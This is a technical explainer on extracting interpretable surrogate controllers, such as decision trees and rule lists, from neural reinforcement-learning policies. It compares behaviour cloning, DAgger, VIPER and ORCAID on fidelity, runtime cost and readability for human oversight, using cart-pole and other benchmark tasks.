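# Fidelity and runtime cost in interpretable surrogate controllers for human oversight

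## What a surrogate controller is and how an overseer can use it

A surrogate controller is a readable substitute for a controller that people can't read, usually a neural network that has learned by trial and error to steer a vehicle, balance a mechanism or run other equipment. The surrogate is a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program that engineers have trained to choose the same actions. An engineer may want a surrogate because it runs on a cheap chip, and a safety reviewer may want one because she can check it line by line, but the same surrogate may not suit both.

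### Reinforcement learning

These networks are trained with reinforcement learning, a method for tasks that require a long series of decisions. *Basic Usage*, the introductory guide to the Gymnasium software library of practice tasks, describes a loop in which the program takes an action, the environment changes, and the program receives a new observation and a reward, a number that is positive when the action helped. The loop repeats until the episode ends.

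The *state* is the situation of the environment at a given moment. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the program observes to the action it takes, and the *return* is the total reward the policy collects over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return.

The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on. For a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and an action $a$,

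$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $a$ is the first action, $\pi$ chooses all the later ones, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at or just below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, give the version for the best possible policy. A program that has learned good Q-values needs no separate policy, because it can simply take the action with the highest one. The gap between two Q-values also tells an engineer how much the choice between those actions matters.

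### Cart-pole, and a controller in three lines

Cart-pole is a standard test task, small enough to follow by hand. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, the cart runs along a track, and the policy has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the policy receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has two actions, a push to the left and a push to the right, both with the same fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so 500 is the highest possible return. (An older version stops at 200.)

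Each step lasts 0.02 seconds in a copy of the task on docs.rs, whose comments describe its constants as identical to Gymnasium's, and in the version in MTEnv, another library of test tasks. The control period, the time between two successive decisions, is therefore 20 milliseconds, and a perfect episode lasts ten seconds.

Suppose the pole leans 11 degrees to the right and is slowly falling further. Pushing the cart left tips the pole past the limit almost at once, so that action has a Q-value of only a few points. Pushing the cart right brings it back under the pole, and the Q-value of that action may be in the hundreds. When the pole is upright and still, the two Q-values are nearly equal, so either action is acceptable.

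A neural policy computes the push from the four inputs in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, the next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the last layer produces a score for each action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard network with two layers of 64 units, which has about 4,600 weights for cart-pole. The cart-pole network of Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had 38,531. Anyone can print these weights, but hardly any of them corresponds to a fact about poles or carts, because each one affects the push only in combination with the rest. Mern and colleagues point out that people struggle to understand a whole model even when it has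 a small number of interacting terms. An inspector can run the network on as many states as she likes, but she still has to guess what it does in the states she did not try.

Compare the policy that Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, found by evolutionary search, a method that mutates and recombines candidate rules and keeps the best. It has two tests. Written as a decision tree, it takes three lines:

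```
if pole angle <= -0.02 rad:                    push left
else if pole angular velocity <= -0.30 rad/s:  push left
else:                                          push right
```

A decision tree chooses an action through a chain of yes-or-no tests, each on one input. Negative numbers here mean "to the left", and 0.02 radians is a little over one degree. If the pole is exactly upright but swinging left at 0.5 radians per second, the first test fails, the second succeeds, and the cart moves left to get under the pole. Shahnazari and colleagues report that this policy consistently earned the maximum score of 500. Their search scored each candidate on only five episodes, so the policy may not earn that score from every starting position.

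This tree is not strictly a surrogate, because it had no *teacher*, the opaque policy that a surrogate imitates. The evolutionary search learned the rule directly from the task, and Vos and Verwer trained their trees the same way. But *distillation*, which trains a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one, can produce a tree just as small. Dahlin and colleagues ran their 38,531-parameter network for 750 episodes of the 200-step version, recorded about 148,000 state-action pairs, and fitted trees of various depths to them. The smallest tree to match the network's perfect score over 100 test episodes had six parameters, an input and a threshold for each of its three tests.

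### Kinds of readable policy

An ordered rule list is closely related to the tree. In the format that Shahnazari and colleagues use, each rule joins one or more threshold tests with "and". The controller checks the rules from top to bottom and takes the action given by the first rule whose tests all hold. If no rule applies, it takes a fallback action.

A linear policy multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. One such policy for cart-pole, in *EVOTER* (2022), compares 0.11 times the cart's velocity with 0.87 times the pole's angle. On a graph of velocity against angle, the boundary between "left" and "right" is a slanted line. An ordinary decision tree can divide that graph only parallel to its axes, so it approximates the line with a staircase, which takes four levels of tests in *EVOTER*.

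Oblique trees avoid the staircase by testing a weighted sum of the inputs at each split. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, write the test as $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} \le b$, where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ their weights and $b$ the threshold. Such a tree needs far fewer splits to follow a slanted or curved boundary, but each split is harder to understand. An operator can make sense of "the pole leans left" more easily than a sum of 0.11 parts velocity and 0.87 parts angle, which has no everyday name.

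Short programs can take an even freer form. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) prints a cart-pole controller as a commented function. The function assigns weights to the four inputs, nearly doubles the weight on angular velocity when it predicts that the pole will lean further, and adds corrections when the pole or cart has gone too far. A programmer can follow it with the help of the comments, but working out its action by hand fifty times would be harder.

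### Fidelity, runtime cost and readability

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's behaviour matches the teacher's. The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of tested states in which both choose the same action. Fidelity differs from return, and Dahlin and colleagues and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report them separately. A surrogate can balance the pole perfectly while pushing left in many states where the teacher pushes right, so it can perform well and still describe its teacher poorly. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that a lower average error in copying the teacher did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations can compound and carry the system into states the teacher would not have reached.

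Runtime cost is the time, memory and energy that a deployed policy needs to produce its actions. It excludes training. Decision latency, the time from receiving an observation to issuing the action, matters most for control and must not exceed the control period. On cart-pole, the three-line tree makes at most two comparisons per decision, while the 64-unit network performs about 4,500 multiplications.

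Readability is harder to pin down, and researchers usually measure something near it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) splits it in two, with the time to compute one action standing in for a person's effort in working out that action, and the policy's size in bytes standing in for the effort of reading all of it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the depth of the tree, since depth limits the longest path an auditor must trace. All of these are measures of size, and size can mislead. The cart-pole policy in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) consists of a single test:

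$$\left|-0.18\,\hat{x}_0\hat{x}_2^{-2} - 0.63\,\hat{x}_3^{-2} + 0.67\right| - 0.24 \le 0$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$, $\hat{x}_2$ and $\hat{x}_3$ are rescaled versions of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The formula fits on one line, but most people would find the three-line tree easier to use. Showing that the formula pushes the cart the right way requires working through separate cases, as the accompanying explanation does.

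These qualities conflict mainly because closer copying tends to need a bigger surrogate. The teacher's boundary between "left" and "right" may curve through four dimensions, and a tree follows a curve more closely by adding more cuts. The size needed also depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Vos and Verwer reached near-optimal returns on cart-pole with four leaves (a leaf is an endpoint of the tree that specifies an action), but a variant in which the pole starts hanging down needed 64 or more. They concede that even their smaller tree for that variant, limited to 32 leaves, may be too large for anyone to interpret completely. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) reports a distilled tree with 9,757 nodes that earned a return of 4,014, compared with its teacher's 4,189, on a harder task than cart-pole.

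That tree also shows why runtime cost and readability need separate measures. If it is well balanced, its longest path has around 13 tests. Any processor can run those instantly, and a patient person could trace one decision, but nobody will read the whole tree.

Simplifying a surrogate can make its control less precise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* describes a cart-pole teacher network that can vary the force of its push continuously, and a surrogate tree that has a fixed set of force levels, one per leaf. As a result, the tree does not hold the pole exactly upright as the network does. The pole rocks about that position while the push flips from side to side. More leaves would give finer force levels but make the tree longer to read.

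This conflict is not universal. The six-parameter tree of Dahlin and colleagues lost no return, at least over 200 steps, and *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) makes the claim in its title for trees with linear tests, measuring complexity by depth. Both results come from simple tasks. It is more useful for an overseer to ask how large a surrogate her own system needs, which depends on what she wants the surrogate for.

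### Acting, watching and explaining

A surrogate can replace its teacher, reading the sensors and issuing the actions itself. Runtime cost matters most in this use because the machine's own processor must compute each action within the control period. Dahlin and colleagues cite real-time limits and small devices as reasons some applications cannot run a large network. The surrogate must also earn an adequate return. Fidelity matters only as a means to that return, so the surrogate may keep the pole up in a different way from its teacher. Readable policies can also control physical systems. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) learned an equation for a physical cart-pole from recordings of people playing with it, again without a teacher, and their first attempt balanced the pole. Replacement has a large advantage for an overseer because the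 policy she reads is the one that runs.

In the second arrangement, the teacher keeps control and the surrogate runs next to it as a *parallel monitor*, taking no action but reporting when the two disagree. Fidelity matters most in this arrangement. At fifty decisions a second, a surrogate with 99 per cent action agreement would raise an alarm every two seconds on average, and if the teacher is working properly, all of those alarms are false. An operator would soon switch it off. Perfect agreement would be no better, because a monitor that copies the teacher in every state also copies its mistakes and never reports anything. The operator needs a surrogate that agrees with the teacher in ordinary operation and disagrees when the teacher does something odd. Latency also matters if the alarm has to arrive in time to stop an action, but much less if it only prompts a later review.

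In the third use, people study the surrogate to understand the teacher. Readability matters most, and running speed hardly matters because they can take an afternoon over it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) includes a questionnaire about a cart-pole tree. One question describes a cart at position 0.3 whose pole has an angle of −0.2 and a velocity of 0.1, and asks which way the tree pushes. The first test in the three-line tree above would make it push left. A harder question is whether the tree is symmetric, given that the physics is the same when left and right are swapped. The three-line tree is not symmetric. It pushes left when the pole is at 0.05 and swinging left at 0.4, and it also pushes left in the mirror-image state, where it ought to push right.

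A reviewer could find that flaw by hand in a few minutes, but would be unlikely to find it by inspecting 38,531 weights. If the tree were a surrogate, however, the asymmetry might have entered during distillation, so she would have to try the two states on the network itself before concluding that it has the same flaw. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned this kind of check into a procedure. They mirrored the rules of their surrogate, let the mirrored rules override the teacher in part of the state space, and checked whether the return increased. An increase exposed a weakness in the teacher.

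An overseer can also read a surrogate while the system is running. Mern and colleagues consider a person who must approve each action before the system takes it, such as an analyst who receives recommendations during a cyber attack. Their surrogate is a different kind of tree, in which each node is a future action shown with the probability that the policy will reach it. The analyst can therefore see the likely course of events before agreeing to the first step. Time is short here too, but the limit is the analyst's reading speed rather than processor speed.

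### Surrogates of the environment

Engineers also use "surrogate model" for a fast approximation of a simulator, and the two senses are easy to confuse because both appear in reinforcement learning. A surrogate of the environment takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. For cart-pole, it would take the four inputs and a push and return the four inputs 20 milliseconds later. It replaces a slow simulator or an expensive experiment while a policy is being trained, so its speed shortens training and its errors are errors about physics. A surrogate controller takes only the state and returns the push. It replaces or accompanies an existing policy, and its errors are departures from that policy. One project may need both kinds. The method of Mern and colleagues, for example, builds its surrogate of the policy by simulating possible futures, which requires a model of the environment.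 From here on, "surrogate" means the readable policy.

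## How a surrogate is extracted from a neural controller

Distillation starts from examples that each pair a state with the action the teacher takes there. Fitting a tree to these examples is ordinary supervised learning, and standard software does it in seconds. Choosing the states is harder, because a surrogate copies its teacher well only in situations that resemble its examples, and its own mistakes can lead it into situations unlike them. The main extraction methods differ mostly in how they collect states and how much weight they give to each one.

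### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. An engineer runs the teacher, records every state it passes through along with its action, and fits the surrogate to the record. Dahlin and colleagues made their cart-pole trees this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the method as

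$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the teacher, $\Pi$ is the set of candidate surrogates (such as all trees with at most eight leaves), and $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement, for example 1 for a different action and 0 for the same one. The average runs over $d_{\pi^*}$, the states that the teacher visits. Once the surrogate is in control, however, it visits the states that its own actions lead to.

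Suppose a good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole within two degrees of vertical. The record then contains thousands of nearly upright states and none at eight degrees. The fitted tree still produces an action at eight degrees, because its leaves cover every possible state, but it had no examples near that angle to learn from. If the tree pushes the wrong way once at two degrees, the pole leans to three and leaves the recorded range. The action in the leaf that now applies may come from states where the pole was upright and the cart was drifting. Another wrong push takes the pole to five degrees, even further from any example, where the tree is more likely to err again.

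Ross and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the teacher's states in which the surrogate picks a different action, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, and $J$ the total expected cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The limit grows with the square of $T$ because the surrogate can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them. In cart-pole, $T$ is 500, and each step after the pole falls counts as one lost step. A tree that agrees with its teacher in 99.9 per cent of the recorded states could lose 250 steps, half the maximum return. At 99 per cent agreement the limit is 2,500 steps, which guarantees nothing because an episode has only 500.

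This is a worst case, although Ross and colleagues point to problems where cloning does perform that badly. Cloning usually does better on cart-pole, as the six-parameter tree of Dahlin and colleagues shows, probably because a wrong push near the upright position does little harm if the next push corrects it. An engineer cannot tell from a high agreement score on the teacher's log which of these situations she is in.

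### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect examples in the states the surrogate itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The teacher drives for some episodes, and the engineer records its states and actions.
2. She fits a first surrogate to this record.
3. The surrogate drives. In every state it reaches, the teacher computes the action it would have taken, but the surrogate's action is the one that moves the machine.
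4. She adds these states, labelled with the teacher's actions, to all the earlier data and fits a new surrogate to the whole set.
5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the surrogate that does best in a validation test.

In the cart-pole example, the first tree lets the pole lean to five degrees, the teacher labels that state with a push to the right, and the second tree trains on that example. If the second tree fails in a different state, the third round adds the teacher's label for that state. The old data is kept because a tree fitted only to the latest round could learn to recover from five degrees but get worse at normal balancing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive data collection loop around it.

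The first surrogates are often so poor that they reach states no later surrogate will visit, and labels for those states are wasted. DAgger therefore has an optional setting in which the teacher controls the system for a share of the steps, and that share shrinks from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the teacher has control only in the first round, often worked best.

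One experiment used a racing game in which a human player supplied the correct steering. Each round is slow when a person has to label thousands of states. When the teacher is a neural network, each label takes one evaluation of the network, so an engineer can run dozens of rounds.

DAgger also has a better guarantee. With enough rounds, at least one of the surrogates has a cost of at most $J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the surrogates visit, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. On cart-pole, $u$ is small for most states, but close to the 12-degree limit one wrong push ends the episode and loses all the remaining reward.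 Basic DAgger counts a recoverable mistake and an episode-ending one as one disagreement each.

### VIPER

A tree with few leaves has to disagree with its teacher somewhere. VIPER, the algorithm that *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduced in 2018, steers those disagreements towards states where they cost little. It runs the DAgger loop and gives each collected state the weight

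$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the teacher stays in control, which equals the Q-value of the teacher's own choice. The second term is the Q-value of the worst available action. The weight is therefore the most that one bad decision in that state can cost. Here it is for the two cart-pole states compared earlier, with invented Q-values:

| State | Q(left) | Q(right) | V | Weight |
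|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright and still, cart in the middle | 480 | 478 | 480 | 2 |
| Pole 11 degrees to the right and falling | 4 | 400 | 400 | 396 |

Suppose the data contain 990 states like the upright one and 5 like the falling one. A tree that always pushes left agrees with the teacher in 99.5 per cent of them, but it drops the pole. A fitting program limited to a few tests gains little accuracy by using one on 5 examples out of 995. VIPER changes this by drawing a new training set from the old one, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight. The upright states have a total weight of 990 × 2 = 1,980, and the falling ones 5 × 396 = 1,980, so each group makes up about half of the new set. A tree that always pushes left is now wrong about half the time, so the fitting program will use one of its first tests to tell the two situations apart.

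The fitting program itself stays as it was. VIPER uses CART, a standard method from the 1980s that builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each node the single test that best separates the labels. Since the resampled data already carry the weights, CART does not need to know about Q-values. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that scored best in cross-validation. (The performance bounds in the paper strictly apply to an idealised version of the algorithm, because CART lacks a mathematical property they depend on.)

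The weight equals the loss from choosing the wrong action when there are only two, but it can overstate that loss when there are three or more. For example, if one action is disastrous and the other two are equally good, the state gets a large weight even though a tree that confuses the two good actions performs no worse.

The clearest evidence that the weighting helps comes from Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, in which the final score runs from −21 to 21. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* compares the smallest tree that reached a given score with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger:

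| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The teacher, a deep Q-network, and the 769-node tree both averaged a perfect 21.0 over 50 games. VIPER needed 80 rounds of ten games each to produce the tree. The middle row, at a score of 20, matters most to someone who wants to read the tree. There, weighting shrinks the tree by a factor of 27, to 63 tests and 64 leaves, which a determined person could study in a day or so. Raising the score from 20 to 21 requires a tree six times as large.

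On a variant of cart-pole where the cart also has to travel to the right, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) earned the maximum return of 200. In the same paper, fitted Q-iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy without a trained teacher, had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. Newer methods without a teacher, such as those of Vos and Verwer and of Shahnazari and colleagues, do much better.

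### Where VIPER runs into trouble

VIPER needs Q-values, which many teachers don't produce. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common training methods, adjusts the policy directly and yields a probability for each action. For such teachers, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* replaces the Q-value with the logarithm of the action's probability. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the two highest logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With only two actions, these substitutes give the same number.

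The substitute weights measure how sure the teacher is, which is only a rough guide to how much a mistake would matter. If a PPO teacher gives its preferred push a probability of 60 per cent in the upright state above and 99.9 per cent in the falling one, the weights are 0.4 and 6.9. The falling state still gets more weight, but the ratio is only 17, compared with 198 for the invented Q-values. A teacher can also be nearly certain about a choice that hardly matters, and the substitute weight would then lead the tree to put leaves in the wrong place.

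*DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train readable programs directly, used VIPER with PPO teachers as a comparison. The trees matched their teacher on cart-pole and did well on two other small control tasks. They fell well short on DoorKey, a grid puzzle about fetching a key to open a door (0.55 against the teacher's 0.97), and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task (164 against 283). Weak weights, trees that are too small, or inputs that do not suit threshold tests could contribute to such a gap.

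*SPOT* (2025) raises a more basic objection to imitation, which it calls the imitation gap. The best policy that fits into a small tree may behave quite differently from the best policy of any size. For example, a neural lander might save fuel with a late, finely timed burn that takes hundreds of leaves to copy, while a slow, cautious descent would fit into ten. A ten-leaf tree fitted to the late burn copies it badly and may crash. *SPOT* therefore searches for the tree with the highest return, without imitating the teacher. This works well when the tree will replace the network, but it does not help an overseer who wants to monitor or understand the network, because a tree optimised on its own is no evidence about what the network does.

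*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that VIPER does not scale well to tasks with many inputs or continuous actions. The 9,757-node tree mentioned earlier kept 96 per cent of its teacher's return on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 inputs and six joint torques to set, but it was too large to read.

### ORCAID: continuous actions

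A leaf in an ordinary decision tree holds a fixed action, so the tree needs many leaves to copy a smoothly changing force. ORCAID, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published in July 2026, puts a small formula in each leaf and uses oblique splits, so one leaf can cover a region that would otherwise need dozens.

ORCAID first runs the teacher and records the states, rescaling every continuous input to lie between 0 and 1. The teacher spends most of its time in a few situations, which would otherwise dominate the fit. ORCAID therefore groups similar states into clusters and keeps only the centre of each, so a situation recorded ten thousand times may count no more than one recorded fifty times. It then picks centres at random, adds a little random noise to their continuous inputs, and computes the teacher's action in each resulting state. The noise provides examples near the teacher's path,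 where a slightly inaccurate surrogate is likely to end up. Sampling the whole state space evenly would also cover this region, but the number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of inputs.

Next, ORCAID builds the tree from the top down. At each node it fits one linear formula per action to all the examples there. If the formula is accurate enough, the node becomes a leaf. If not, ORCAID looks for the weighted sum of inputs that best divides the examples in two, judging each candidate split by

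$$\ell(\mathbf{w},b) = \frac{|L|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_L + \frac{|R|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_R$$

$L$ and $R$ are the examples on either side of the split, $N$ is their total number, and each MSE is the mean squared error after fitting a separate linear formula to that side. A good split therefore leaves each side nearly linear. There are infinitely many possible slanted splits, so ORCAID first compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions and tries many random splits, each drawn through a handful of recorded states. If the best split is still too inaccurate, an evolutionary search improves it.

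In the last stage, ORCAID makes the surrogate smaller. It drops an input from a leaf's formula when the input's coefficient is tiny or when removing it barely raises the error. It merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both almost as well as their separate formulas, then simplifies the logical conditions that define the merged regions. The whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop, which adds to the training data only states where the surrogate and teacher differ strongly.

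In the Mountain Car task, for example, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb out directly, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues obtained a surrogate with two rules that performed as well as the teacher. In one region of the state space the engine force is $0.8x + 0.4$, and everywhere else it is $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. Both inputs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. A reader can therefore check in a few seconds that the surrogate always pushes right in the first region and left everywhere else.

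### How ORCAID compares

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine simulated tasks against three established methods. CART with a DAgger loop, which is roughly VIPER without its weights, produces plain trees. Cubist produces a list of rules, each with simple threshold tests as conditions and a linear formula as the result. RuleFit turns rules into extra yes-or-no inputs for one linear formula. Each figure below averages nine runs, with three surrogates for each of three teachers. Each cell lists the surrogate's return as a percentage of the teacher's, the model size, and the mean squared error of the actions on test states, in thousandths. Errors are comparable only within a row.

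| Task | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 24 / 17 | 99 / 185 / 20 | 97 / 49 / 22 | 82 / 61 / 36 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 59 / 24 | 93 / 1,625 / 37 | 95 / 250 / 21 | 60 / 43 / 104 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 316 / 71 | 39 / 4,099 / 102 | 88 / 1,161 / 64 | 79 / 137 / 100 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 19 / 15 | 85 / 848 / 7 | 82 / 27 / 8 | 78 / 61 / 13 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 146 / 12 | 5 / 4,147 / 42 | 69 / 1,595 / 12 | 7 / 94 / 43 |
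| Reacher | 80 / 457 / 3 | 56 / 3,328 / 7 | 81 / 4,820 / 2 | 42 / 212 / 8 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 62 / 59 | 95 / 2,384 / 58 | 101 / 2,761 / 36 | 87 / 109 / 65 |
| Hopper | 89 / 720 / 51 | 17 / 4,238 / 56 | 86 / 850 / 46 | 85 / 287 / 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 78 / 3,215 / 51 | 47 / 6,032 / 72 | 85 / 7,500 / 42 | 46 / 721 / 81 |

ORCAID's surrogates achieve high return for their size. On Swimmer, ORCAID keeps 90 per cent of the teacher's return with a model of size 62, while Cubist needs 2,761 to match the teacher fully. On the double pendulum, where a small error in force topples two poles stacked end to end on a cart, only ORCAID works reliably. RuleFit's models are often smaller but usually lose much more return. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, however, RuleFit comes within four points of ORCAID at less than half the size.

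The paper's claim that ORCAID also copies the teacher more accurately is weaker, because Cubist has the lower error on seven of the nine tasks and ties on another. An overseer who needs a close copy for monitoring and doesn't mind a long rule list might reasonably prefer Cubist. The HalfCheetah result is also less certain than the table suggests, because a more detailed table in the same paper gives ORCAID 84 per cent of the return at the same size.

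Reported sizes also need care because they are calculated differently for ORCAID and plain trees. ORCAID's size is the number of non-zero weights in the tests, plus the number of conditions that define the regions, plus the number of non-zero coefficients in the formulas. A plain tree's size is the number of leaves multiplied by the number of inputs, plus the sum of the leaves' depths, so each test counts once for every leaf below it. A tree with a single test on Mountain Car's two inputs has a size of 6. By this formula, the HalfCheetah tree of size 6,032 has only about 200 leaves, whereas the 9,757-node tree from 2018 has nearly 4,900. The gap in leaf counts probably explains much of the difference between their returns, 47 and 96 per cent, though the two teachers were also trained by different methods.

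Lopez-Miguel and colleagues switched off parts of ORCAID one at a time on two tasks to see which ones mattered. Replacing the formulas with fixed actions cut the share of the teacher's return from 92 to 78 per cent on Pendulum and from 90 to 83 per cent on Swimmer, and made the models larger. Without merging, the returns hardly changed but the models grew by 17 to 26 per cent. Removing the DAgger loop made no difference on Pendulum but cut the return on Swimmer from 90 to 72 per cent. A deeper tree recovered only one point of that loss, so extra leaves evidently can't make up for examples from the wrong states.

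### The cost of fitting

An engineer extracts the surrogate once before deployment, and again whenever she retrains the teacher. On Mountain Car, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that extraction took about 5 seconds for a plain tree, 10 for RuleFit, 20 for ORCAID and 40 for Cubist. On HalfCheetah, using a computing cluster, the plain tree took 15 seconds, RuleFit 2 minutes, Cubist 22 minutes and ORCAID 30 minutes. These times include the test episodes between DAgger rounds but not the search for good settings, which can multiply the total. For Swimmer, the researchers tried Cubist with up to 150 rules before settling on 110, while ORCAID needed only five trial depths. Even so, a half-hour extraction is short enough to repeat after every update of the teacher.

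### What extraction needs

Limited access to the controller is more often the obstacle than computing time. Behaviour cloning can work from logs alone, so it is the only one of these methods an overseer can use when the supplier provides recordings of a controller but not the controller itself. DAgger has to query the teacher on states that no log contains, and VIPER also needs the teacher's Q-values or action probabilities. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues warn that without such queries, a surrogate may drift from the teacher's path. Their method assumes that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, so it may be worse at copying a teacher that acts partly at random.

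The DAgger loop also needs an environment where a bad surrogate can safely take control. The early trees will drop the pole or crash the lander many times, which is harmless in a simulator but expensive on a real machine. ORCAID's noise step partly avoids this problem. The teacher can compute an action for a state given as a list of numbers, so the engineer can label states off the usual path without running the machine. However, some of those states may be physically impossible, and the Swimmer result shows that noise alone is sometimes not enough.

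Finally, people have to be able to understand the surrogate's inputs. A tree that tests whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.4 is no easier to understand than a network. But the surrogate can use different inputs from its teacher. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the Pong teacher took screen images as input, while the tree took the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the paddle, extracted from the same images. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a tree learns from sprites (the movable figures in a video game) and their positions on the screen.

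The choice among readable inputs matters as well. On DoorKey, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* fits the same kinds of tree twice, once to the absolute grid positions of the player and objects and once to relations between them, to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the algorithm. A rule such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up" takes one test on a relational input, whereas a tree that uses absolute positions has to encode it separately for each relevant pair of player and key cells.

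Extracted inputs also limit what a surrogate can reveal. If the Pong network reacts to an image flicker that is missing from the extracted numbers, a tree built on those numbers cannot reproduce the reaction, however many leaves it has.

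## How fidelity is measured and what each measure misses

A fidelity score of 80 per cent may mean that a surrogate picks the teacher's action in four states out of five, or that it earns four fifths of the teacher's return. A surrogate can score well on one measure and badly on the other, and both scores depend on where the engineer tests it.

### Action agreement

For a teacher $\pi_T$, a surrogate $\pi_S$ and a set $D$ of $N$ test states, action agreement is

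$$\mathrm{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_S(s) = \pi_T(s)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. Engineers usually run the teacher, set aside some of the recorded states and test the surrogate on those. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, uses 20,000 such state-action pairs.

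A surrogate may score high on fidelity only because its teacher nearly always takes the same action. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a PPO controller for a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves, which chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states. A single leaf, which always gives the same action, covers 89.6 per cent of the samples. If that share also holds for the test states, the other leaves together contribute at most 10.4 points of agreement. A policy that always gave that one action would then agree with the teacher in at least about 68 per cent of states, which is the baseline for judging the tree's 78.3 per cent. In *ReShap* (2026), some teachers' recorded play in two Atari games contained only one distinct action, so a constant policy would score 100 per cent.

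A PPO teacher samples each action from its learned probabilities, so there is no single action for a surrogate to match. Researchers usually compare the surrogate's action with the teacher's most probable one. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* points out that always taking the most probable action is a different policy from sampling, and may get more or less reward. A surrogate can therefore match the most probable action every time and still behave differently from the controller actually running.

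Agreement also counts harmless differences as errors. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) built a pole-balancing task with 100 numbered actions. The force is $3\sin(x)$, where $x$ runs from 0 to $4\pi$ as the action number rises. The sine curve completes two cycles, so nearly every force occurs about four times under different numbers. A surrogate could therefore have zero agreement with its teacher, picking a different number at every step, and still move the cart in almost exactly the same way.

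### The choice of test states

Agreement measured on states the teacher visited shows how well a surrogate running alongside the teacher as a monitor would predict its actions. It is a less reliable guide to how the surrogate would perform if it took over control, because the surrogate's own mistakes can lead it into states missing from the teacher's log, as with the cloned cart-pole tree.

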